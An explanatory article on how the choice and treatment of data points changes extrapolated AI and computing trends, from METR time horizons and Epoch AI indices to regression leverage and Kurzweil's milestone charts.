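# How the choice of data points changes extrapolated trends in AI and computing

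## What a progress trend is and how a date is read from it

A progress trend is a line or curve fitted to dated measurements of a technology, such as the number of components on a chip or the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Forecasters extrapolate the trend, or extend it past the last data point, to estimate when the technology will reach some higher level. The date they get depends on the slope of the line, which depends on which measurements they include.

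METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known trends of this kind. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR refitted the trend with more tasks. The doubling time was again roughly seven months for the whole period, but only 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

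A forecaster may want to know when a trend will reach a level eight doublings above the present one. Eight doublings multiply the present level by 256, which would turn a one-hour horizon into more than six weeks of full-time work. This takes 56 months at seven months per doubling, 32 months at four, and just under 29 months at 3.6. If the count begins in January 2027, the trend reaches that level in September 2031 at the slowest rate and in May 2029 at the fastest.

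### The line on a logarithmic scale

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. That is about 3,300 times as long. On a chart with a linear scale, ten centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would be 0.03 millimetres above the axis, and most of the models in between would also look like zero.

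A logarithmic scale fixes this by giving equal ratios equal heights, so a quantity that grows by the same factor every year follows a straight line. Poleg's *Old/New* plots record training runs this way, with each step up the axis marking a tenfold increase. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the straight line on METR's chart is already exponential growth, so a point well above it suggests even faster growth. METR chose a straight line on this scale because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve.

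The fitted line is

log₂(y) = a + bt

where y is the quantity, t is time in years, a is the height of the line at t = 0 and b is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is 1/b years. To find the date t* at which the line reaches a target Y, put Y in place of y and solve:

t* = (log₂(Y) − a) / b

Or, starting from the height y₀ of the line at some date t₀:

t* = t₀ + (1/b) × log₂(Y / y₀)

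Analysts usually choose a and b by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because those distances are measured on a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same at two seconds as at two hours.

Kwa and colleagues took one working month, 167 hours, as their target. Reaching it from o3's 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings. At their exact figure of 207 days per doubling, counting from o3's release in April 2025 gives December 2028. Their central estimate was later, in mid-2029, because o3 lay above the trend line and their formula starts from the line, not from the latest model. With the slope of 2024 and 2025 alone, half of the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027.

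An error in the trend's level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If every horizon were too high by a factor of ten, the true line would run 3.3 doublings lower, and every forecast date would be about 23 months later with a seven-month doubling time, or 12 months later with a 3.6-month doubling time. An error in the doubling time shifts the dates of distant targets more. If the estimated doubling time is one month too short, the forecast date is one month too early for a target one doubling away and eight months too early for a target eight doublings away.

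### Hardware, training compute, time horizon and the ECI

Hardware measures are the oldest series and the easiest to define. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. His prediction became known as Moore's law. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with it. Other hardware series track the speed of the fastest computers or the cost of a calculation.

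Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often don't disclose it, in which case Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. When the architecture and data are known, staff count the operations. For a typical language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters, times the number of training examples, times the number of passes through the data. When those details aren't known, staff multiply the total chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed achieved in training, typically 30 to 50%.

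For example, OpenAI reported that training its largest ImageGPT model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI labels each estimate of a model's training compute as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30, and its GPT-4 estimate is in the least precise group. It estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, which means doubling every 5.6 months (to convert an annual factor g, divide 12 months by log₂ g). At that rate, a tenfold error in one model's estimate equals about a year and a half of growth. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of roughly 5 times a year since 2020, and the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

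The time horizon takes more work to build. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks, which range from a few seconds of work to many hours, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks, including most of the longest, it has to rely on estimates instead. AI models then attempt each task several times. For each model the researchers fit a curve to the successes and failures:

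probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is exactly one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

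The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many tests at once. A single benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, is of little use over long periods, because old models score near zero on hard benchmarks and new models score near 100% on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to join benchmarks together through the models that have scores on several of them. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The formula resembles METR's:

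expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. The fit estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

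The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a model's score can change when new models or benchmarks enter the data, even if nobody retests the model.

Analysts fit the straight line to the ECI score without taking a logarithm, so the slope is in points per year and there is no doubling time. In the date formula, the target score replaces log₂(Y). When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues made a similar conversion in their own units. They extended the trend of record-setting models to October 2028 and got the equivalent of a 17-week time horizon, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate does not reach one month until mid-2029.

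Equal distances on these charts may not represent equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature. There is direct evidence of this for the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

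By Lee's figures, the time horizon of leading models rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, which covers most of the easy stretch of the scale. The scale may therefore explain some of the steeper slope since 2023, but not all of it, because time horizons have kept doubling quickly well above 30 minutes.

### Choices before the fit

Before fitting anything, the analyst has to settle at least five matters.

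- Which events count. Epoch AI keeps a database of over 3,500 models and flags some as notable, for example because they improved on the best benchmark result, drew more than 1,000 citations or had very wide use. METR has no complete list to choose from. It measures the models it has the capacity to test, and says that its results are not a full record of the most capable ones.
- Whether only records count. Many trends use only the frontier set, the models or machines that set a record when released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this the default and tries three alternatives: major numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily score interpolated between records. Daily interpolation keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. A records-only rule also favours lucky measurements, because a model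 that scores too high by chance enters the set and a model that scores too low drops out. For training compute, Epoch AI uses "frontier" more loosely, for models in the top 10 at release. Another version of Epoch AI's database page draws the line at the top 5.
- Where the series starts and ends. METR's seven months and 131 days differ mainly in the start date, 2019 or 2023.
- Which class of system is included. In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year for all notable models since 2010 and 9.5 times a year for notable language models since June 2017. The kind of task matters as well: in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), doubling times across software and reasoning tests ran from two to six months.
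- How each point is measured and dated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking account of failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%, yet no variation in the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The formula explains how both can be true. A correction that multiplies every point by a similar factor changes a and leaves b almost alone. A correction that falls mainly on old models or mainly on new ones tilts the line. Dates need a rule too, and METR uses the day of a model's first public announcement.

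### Past speed, future speed and new results

People use the same chart to judge how fast progress was, how fast it will be, and whether a new result fits the trend, but these questions need different evidence.

The slope of a trend describes how fast progress was over a stated period for a stated set of models, with a margin of error. For 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. A doubling time of seven months since 2019 and one of four months since 2023 can both be correct because they cover different periods.

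Predicting future progress from a trend requires the further assumption that whatever drove the trend will continue at the same pace. The margin of error on the past slope doesn't account for the chance that it won't. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval for the date of the one-month horizon was only about two years wide, but they attributed most of their uncertainty to things the interval left out, namely future changes in the trend and doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work. They expected the automation of AI research to speed the trend up and limits on computing power to slow it down. Choosing which period to fit also means guessing which past conditions will continue. A long series averages over conditions that may have ended, while a recent one has few data points, such as the seven models in their 2024–2025 fit.

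To judge whether a new result fits a trend, an analyst compares its distance from the earlier line with the usual scatter around that line and with the error in the new measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months before. Lee points out that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the test suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. That range spans almost four doublings and includes the previous leader's six hours, though many readers took the result as a sign of acceleration.

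## How far a single point can move a fitted line

Adding a new result to the data and refitting the trend changes the line that people will use to judge the next result. The size of the change depends on how far the result lies from the line and how far its date is from the average date in the series. A surprising result can change the doubling time a lot if it comes at the end of the series, but barely changes it if it comes in the middle.

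### The slope

For points with dates tᵢ and heights yᵢ on the log₂ scale, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / S, where S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the average date, ȳ is the average height, and S is the sum of the squared deviations of the dates, which is larger when the dates are more spread out. Each height affects the slope in proportion to its date's distance from the average date. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) explains, the fitted line always passes through the average height at the average date, so a point on that date has no effect on the slope, whatever its height. Changing the height at date tᵢ by d changes the slope by (tᵢ − t̄)d / S.

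Suppose that six yearly measurements, from year 0 to year 5, have log₂ values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The fitted line doubles every 12 months and reaches level 20 in year 20. The average date is year 2.5, so the last point is 2.5 years from the average, and S is 17.5. Raising the last point by 2, which makes that measurement four times as high, increases the slope by 2.5 × 2 / 17.5, or 0.29 doublings a year. The table compares this with the same change elsewhere in the series.

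| Change to the data | Doublings per year | Doubling time | Level 20 in year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 12.0 months | 20.0 |
| Year 5 up by 2 | 1.29 | 9.3 months | 15.9 |
| Year 2 up by 2 | 0.94 | 12.7 months | 20.7 |
| Year 0 up by 2 | 0.71 | 16.8 months | 26.5 |
| All six points up by 2 | 1.00 | 12.0 months | 18.0 |

Raising the last point alone brings the forecast forward by 4.1 years, but raising all six points by the same amount brings it forward by only two years. The oldest measurement affects the slope as much as the newest, though it usually gets less attention.

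### Leverage and influence

Leverage measures how strongly a point can pull the line because of its date:

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / S

where n is the number of points. If a point's height changes, h is the fraction of that change by which the line moves at the same date. The 1/n comes from the point's share in the average height, and the other term comes from its effect on the slope. In the example, h is 0.52 for years 0 and 5 but only 0.18 for years 2 and 3. Raising the last point by 2 therefore lifts the line by 1.05 in year 5.

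The leverages in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the average is 2/n. In *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) suggested looking closely at any point with more than twice the average leverage. In an evenly spaced series, the end points move a forecast more than any others, but their leverage is always below 4/n, so this rule never flags them.

AI models are released at uneven intervals. Epoch AI fits its current ECI trend to 13 record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), released from September 2024 to June 2026. Based on the release dates, the earliest model, o1-mini, has a leverage of 0.36, above the high-leverage threshold of 0.31. GPT-5 Pro, released near the middle of the period, has a leverage of 0.08. If o1-mini's true score were at the bottom of its 90% range, 3.7 points lower, the slope would rise from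 14.2 to 15.2 points a year. An error of the same size in GPT-5 Pro's score would change the slope by only 0.1 points a year.

High leverage doesn't mean that a point has changed the fit. Influence is the change that actually occurs, and an analyst can calculate it by dropping the point:

b − b₍₋ᵢ₎ = (tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / [S(1 − hᵢ)]

Here b₍₋ᵢ₎ is the slope without point i, and eᵢ is the point's residual, its vertical distance from the line fitted to all the points. The formula multiplies the residual by the point's distance from the average date. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for how much the point has already pulled the line towards itself.

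This correction matters most at the end of a short series. The raised point in year 5 is 2 above the line fitted to the other five points, but only 0.95 above the line fitted to all six. An analyst who checks only residuals for outliers would see less than half of the deviation. With the correction, the formula gives 2.5 × 0.95 / (17.5 × 0.48), or 0.29, which is the amount the point added to the slope.

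Penn State's *Influential Points* distinguishes outliers from high-leverage points by adding a different point to the same 20 points each time. The line fitted to the original 20 has a slope of 5.12. An outlier near the average x value lowers the slope to 5.04, and a point far to the right but close to the line lowers it to 4.93. A point that is both far to the right and far below the line lowers it to 3.32.

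Dropping points one at a time can miss the combined effect of a group. In the six-point example, if year 4 and year 5 are both raised by 2, the slope is 1.46. Dropping year 5 only lowers it to 1.40, so the result looks robust, but dropping both points returns it to 1. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University warn about such clusters and note that there are soon too many possible groups to check them all, so the analyst has to think about which points belong together. Two models built on the same new method are an obvious group to test.

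### Errors in level and errors in slope

An error in the doubling time matters more for a distant target than an error in the level, as Kwa and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's o1 model. It had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings below their one-month target, which would take 4.8 years to reach at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching the target would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

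If a fitted slope is wrong by Δb, the line is wrong at date T by Δb × (T − t̄), where t̄ is the mean date of the data, plus any error in the line's average height. The error from the slope therefore grows with distance from t̄. Raising the last of the six points by 2 makes the line 1.05 too high in year 5 and 5.3 too high in year 20. These errors are on a base-2 log scale, so one measurement that is too high by a factor of four makes the year-20 forecast too high by a factor of 40.

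Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's time horizon. If a test suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the slope changes little, as in the last row of the table.

### The prediction interval for the next point

Suppose that measurements scatter around a true straight line with standard deviation σ, and that their errors are independent. The forecast for a new point at date T is

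ŷ = ȳ + b(T − t̄)

It can miss for three reasons. The average height ȳ has a variance of σ²/n, and the slope has a variance of σ²/S, which the forecast multiplies by (T − t̄)². The new point also has its own scatter, with variance σ². These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

variance of the miss = σ² × [1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)²/S]

Nobody knows σ, so analysts estimate it from the residuals with s² = Σeᵢ² / (n − 2). They subtract 2 because the fit has already used the data to choose a slope and an intercept. If the errors are also normally distributed, the prediction interval is

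ŷ ± q × s × √[1 + 1/n + (T − t̄)²/S]

where q comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, q is 2.78 with six points and approaches 1.96 as the number of points grows. Hoaglin and Welsch use the same standard error to test whether an existing point is surprising. They leave it out of the fit, predict it from the others and divide the miss by its standard error.

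The confidence interval for the line has the same formula without the 1 under the square root. It describes where the true line may be, while the prediction interval also includes the scatter of one new measurement around that line. Suppose the six points had the same fitted line but a scatter of s = 0.5. For year 6, the 95% confidence interval would be ±1.3 and the prediction interval ±1.9. For year 20 they would be ±5.8 and ±6.0, because most of the uncertainty would then come from the slope. With enough data the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval never becomes narrower than the scatter of single measurements.

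The sum of 1/n and (T − t̄)²/S is the leverage formula evaluated at a future date T. Course notes from Dalhousie University class a prediction as an extrapolation if its leverage is greater than the largest leverage in the data. By that rule, a prediction for year 6 is already an extrapolation, because its leverage is 0.87 and the largest in the series, at the two ends, is 0.52.

The terms under the square root don't account for a change in the true slope. If the rate of progress in the example doubled after year 5, the quantity would reach level 15 in year 10, but the interval for that year would still be 10 ± 2.9. The stated probability holds only if the old trend continues with the same scatter. Epoch AI's published band for the ECI also accounts for errors in the scores, but it depends on the same assumption.

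### What happens when only records count

Selecting only record scores favours lucky ones, and the effect of that luck persists because a running maximum, the highest score so far, never falls. Suppose ten models have the same ability, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the record equals the true ability after one model, but is 0.56 points too high after two, 1.16 after five and 1.54 after ten. A line through the records would slope upwards even though the models had not improved.

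This bias is small when real progress between releases is large compared with the measurement error. A constant bias changes only the level of the fitted line, but one that grows or shrinks over time also changes its slope. More frequent releases make the bias grow, because each release is another chance for a lucky score. In the example, ten equal models would give a record about one point higher than two would. More precise tests make the bias shrink. Periods with many releases also contribute more record points to the fit, so the line follows those periods more closely.

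Some models in the ECI data set records by very small margins. OpenAI's o3-pro entered the frontier set with a score of 147.51, against 147.06 for o3, although its 90% range ran from 145.97 to 151.30. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points. A slightly different score could have kept either model out of the set. Dropping o3-pro changes the slope of the trend by only about 0.02 points a year, because it lies close to the line and not far from the average date.

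A bigger concern is that such points are not independent. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models, and o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that spend more computation on each answer. Records also depend on one another because a lucky score raises the score that every later model must beat. The formulas above assume independent points, so they understate the slope's uncertainty. In a long series where each deviation from the line has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the true standard error of the slope is about 1.7 times what the formula gives.

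### Why a high R² does not validate an extrapolation

R², the share of the variation in the heights that the line accounts for, is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the heights from their average. A quantity that grows by many doublings has a large total variation, so R² can be close to 1 even when individual points are well off the line. If the heights have a standard deviation of three doublings, an R² of 0.96 still leaves a typical residual of 0.6 doublings, or a factor of 1.5.

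A worse forecast can have a higher R². Raising the last of the six points by 2 gives an R² of 0.94 and a forecast date that is 4.1 years off. Raising the year 2 point by the same amount gives an R² of only 0.83, but the date is 0.7 years off. The line follows an error at the end of the series more closely than an error near the middle, which raises R² but makes the forecast worse.

R² also doesn't distinguish between curves that look alike so far. Kwa and colleagues got an R² of at least 0.96 for their exponential trend, but they note that the early part of an S-shaped logistic curve looks very similar. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve that starts at 1, nearly doubles each year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,024. In year 5 its log₂ value is 4.96 instead of 5, and a straight line fitted to the first six yearly log₂ values has an R² above 0.9999. Extended, the line reaches 20 shortly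 after year 20, but the quantity's log₂ value never exceeds 10.

Adding parameters that let the curve level off or accelerate doesn't solve the problem when data are scarce. Kwa and colleagues had data on only 12 frontier models, and they expected a more flexible curve to fit the noise.

### Whether to delete outliers

The best reason to delete a point is that it is wrong and nobody can correct it. The lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of a medical record with a blood pressure of zero. They also support deleting a point that belongs to a different population, such as a burn patient in a study of cancer drugs. The same reasoning applies to leaving a system that plays board games out of a trend for language models. Deleting a bad measurement can also protect a forecast, because a single one at the end of a short series can move the forecast by years.

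Chen, in *Leverage and Influence*, warns against removing outliers, or points far from the line, unless the analyst is sure that errors caused them. An outlier may be an accurate measurement, as with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that did use far more training compute than the trend suggested. In such cases, according to Hoaglin and Welsch, the point may be a reason to question the fitted model. For a progress trend, the slope may have changed.

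Deleting a point also discards information, especially if the point is at either end of the data. In the six-point example, deleting year 5 reduces S from 17.5 to 10 and raises the standard error of the slope by 32% for the same scatter. Deleting year 2 instead raises the standard error by less than 1%.

Removing an outlier can also make predictions look too certain, even when the slope hardly changes. In the Penn State example with an outlier near the middle, removing the point cut the residual standard deviation from 4.7 to 2.6, which makes the prediction interval much narrower. If the process that produced the outlier is still operating, too many new results will fall outside the narrower interval, and the next unusual one will look more surprising than it should.

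Robust regression keeps every point but limits the effect of unusual ones. The Theil–Sen method, for example, takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. When year 5 of the six-point series is raised by 2, ten of the 15 pairs still have a slope of 1, so the doubling time stays at 12 months. This is a drawback if progress has really sped up, because the first fast result has no effect on the slope. If years 4 and 5 are both raised by 2, the estimated slope rises to 1.4. Methods that reduce the weight of large residuals protect less well against a bad point at the end, because that point pulls the line toward itself and so shrinks its own residual.

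A simpler option is to report both fits, with and without the doubtful point, as Penn State does in its examples. Readers can then see whether that one point barely changes the forecast date or moves it by years. Reporting both doesn't settle which fit is right, and it works best when the report also explains what is unusual about the point.

An analyst who chooses which outliers to drop after seeing the forecast can, even unintentionally, keep those that support a favoured date. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this if the rule treats high and low points alike. The rule should also account for the number of points. Hoaglin and Welsch recommend marking any point whose leverage or left-out residual is significant at the 10% level. For the residuals of 13 models, that test would mark about one on average even if nothing were wrong. The Carnegie Mellon University notes suggest dividing the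 threshold by the number of points, which lowers it here to about 0.8%. Hoaglin and Welsch advise investigating marked points rather than deleting them automatically.

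## Lists of historical milestones chosen by judgement

In a series of chips or AI models, each point has a measured value, so deleting one doesn't move the others. Some well-known charts of accelerating progress instead use a chosen list of important events and plot the time from each event to the next, rather than a measured quantity. Adding or removing an event also changes the height of the event before it, so the choice of events shapes the whole curve.

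### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

The best-known example comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that around 2045 machine intelligence would transform human life so deeply that people today can hardly see past the change. The book's "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots just over twenty events on two logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one.

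The oldest events are biological: the origin of life, complex cells, the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), reptiles, mammals, primates and several steps on the human branch. Art, agriculture, writing, printing and the Industrial Revolution follow. The last points are the telephone, electricity and radio (counted as one event), the computer, and the personal computer. The gaps shrink from two billion years (origin of life to complex cells) to 14 years (personal computer to World Wide Web). Because all the points lie close to one straight line, the computer looks like the latest step in a process that began with life.

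The line has a simple meaning. Each gap is about half of the time from the event to the present:

gap ≈ τ / 2

where τ is the number of years before the present. Two billion years is about half of the time since life began, and 14 years is about half of the time from the first personal computers to the book's publication.

### Where the dates came from

Kurzweil wrote that the chart reflected his own view of the key developments, but he argued that the straight line did not depend on his selection. As evidence, he plotted 15 lists of key events from different sources on one chart and got a thicker version of the same line. He based a third chart on a list that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had distilled from such sources.

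In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of the book, Modis (2006) stated that all the data for these charts came from two of his own articles. That fits the second and third charts, but for the first, the source list on the book's website, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cites separate papers on fossils, human evolution and early technology.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how Modis built his list. He collected timelines containing 302 milestones in total from sources such as Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. He sorted the milestones by date, treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone and gave it the average date of its members. This left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

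Modis acknowledged the weaknesses of these timelines. Only 12 were independent. Boyer had supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both relied heavily on the other 12. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's calendar covered the whole period with dates, while the specialists' lists covered shorter periods and gave extra weight to events in their own fields. According to Modis, Kurzweil reached 15 lists by counting Modis's average of 13 of the others as a new source. Modis also objected that Kurzweil treated a high R² as a sign of quality.

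### Extending the line to the present

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum noticed that the first chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

The rule that each gap is half the remaining time gives a similar answer. Starting from a personal computer 30 years ago, the next milestones would come 15 years ago, 7.5 years ago, 3.8 years ago and so on. Eight would have occurred by a month ago, five of them in the last two years. Each would have to be as important as writing or the Industrial Revolution. Kurzweil's caption named one such milestone, the World Wide Web.

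Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot go into the future. He repeated the point in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) and added that he meant the charts only to show that major changes had sped up. He is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only through the previous 30 years, where the axis still works. The straight line failed there, unless seven more milestones had occurred that Kurzweil left out.

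Kevin Kelly made a broader objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be happening then. Measuring time backwards from the present makes the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero at whatever date the author draws the chart. In a real case close to Kelly's imagined one, the American historian Henry Adams tried in 1909 to calculate when the acceleration of history would reach its limit. One version of his calculation gave 1921 and another gave 2025.

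### Splitting and merging events

No rule fixes how large an event has to be to count as one milestone. Kurzweil's first chart counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one milestone but the computer and the personal computer as two. The telephone dates from 1876 and practical radio from the 1890s, so listing them separately would create a gap of about 20 years in the late nineteenth century, where the trend line has gaps of about 60. Combining the computer and the personal computer would leave a gap of more than 40 years at the end of the chart, where the trend line has gaps of about 15 to 30.

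Modis's list groups events more coarsely. A single milestone, dated 50 years before 2000, combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Averaging can also move an event away from its real date. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, but the list puts it at 55 million because it shares a cluster with the first primates.

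Modis's analysis required milestones of equal importance. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one introduced is a constant divided by the time until the next. His rising curve of change therefore plots the reciprocals of these gaps, and he did not separately measure how much the world changed.

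The shrinking gaps between the biological milestones on the chart may only reflect the choice of humans as the end point. Mammals, primates, apes and hominids are successively smaller groups that include our species, and each is more recent than the last. The biologist PZ Myers has pointed out that the ancestry of cows can be divided into similar steps.

### A bias that every list shares

Kurzweil's strongest defence is that authors with different interests produced similar trend lines. Combining their lists reduces errors that differ between lists. For example, if one author dates the first stone tools too early and another too late, the two errors partly cancel in the average. Combining the lists does not reduce an error that all the authors make in the same direction.

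At the end of his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that the whole pattern could arise solely because people know more about recent events than distant ones and collectively remember fewer events as time passes. He had been told that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, but he doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years.

A simple model confirms that it could. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate of ρ per year, but that the chance of an event from τ years ago appearing on a list is k/τ. An event from 1,000 years ago then has a tenth of the chance of one from 100 years ago. The list will contain ρk/τ events per year around that time, so the average gap between them will be

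gap = τ / (ρk)

If ρk equals 2, this is Kurzweil's line, even though nothing has accelerated. Fifteen authors who forget the past at the same rate would all produce the same line. Combining their lists would reduce the scatter and make the false acceleration look more certain.

Some of the acceleration is probably real. Some types of stone tool stayed almost unchanged for hundreds of thousands of years, and if people of that period had produced inventions as important as the printing press every few decades, some trace would probably remain. But the chart can't be used to separate real acceleration from the effect of memory. A hand-picked list can show the order of its events, and that the intervals between particular inventions were far shorter than those between particular steps in evolution, but not a rate of progress, which requires counting events of the same size with the same thoroughness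 in every period.

### The same dates as a hyperbola

Some researchers in Big History, a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as one subject, have taken the pattern more seriously. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, refitted Modis's milestones, leaving out the Big Bang as Kurzweil had done. He replaced each gap with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and let the fit choose the date at which the gaps reach zero. The result was a hyperbola:

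y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

In this formula, y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. It gives about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29 and one per century in 1829, and becomes infinite in 2029. The hyperbola had an R² of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for an exponential, although Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential. Moving the end point from the present to 2029 also removes the absurdity Drum found, because the gap between milestones in 2005 becomes about 12 years instead of about a week.

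*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) compares how two lists of milestones were made, one by Modis and one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Korotayev has many complaints about how such lists select and date their events, but he took them seriously because Panov's list gave almost the same equation as Modis's, with a singularity in 2027. Modis had 27 milestones after the Big Bang and Panov had 20. The lists shared no sources, and only the origin of life had roughly the same name and date on both. Their agreement is good evidence that the curve does not come from one author's quirks, but weaker evidence of a law of history, because both men looked back from around 2000 and may have shared the same bias towards recent events.

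The date depends on only the last few milestones, because moving the end of the curve from 2000 to 2029 makes no difference to the fit for events millions of years old. The last gap in Modis's list is the 45 years from the cluster around 1950 to the one around 1995, which contains the internet and the human genome. Without that gap, the best-fitting date moves from 2029 to about 2005, close to when Modis compiled the list, and R² is still 0.999. Keeping the gap but adding the personal computer as a milestone in 1975, as in Kurzweil's first chart, gives a date of about 2010. Even with Modis's list unchanged, a rough 95% interval for the date is 2003 to 2058, if the gaps scatter independently around the curve.

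Modis fitted two curves to his own list and got very different forecasts. In the first, the change per milestone grows by a constant factor of about 2.1, which also leads to a singularity in calendar time. It put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 they would have been six days apart. The second was an S-curve whose fastest growth was already over, and it put the next milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The S-curve fitted slightly better, but Modis called that a weak argument. He preferred it mainly because he saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone in 2012.

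Scoring these forecasts also takes judgement. Someone who counts ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, as the next milestone would conclude that it came 13 years later than the first curve predicted and 11 years earlier than the second predicted. Someone else might choose an earlier advance in AI, or decide that the next milestone hasn't happened yet.

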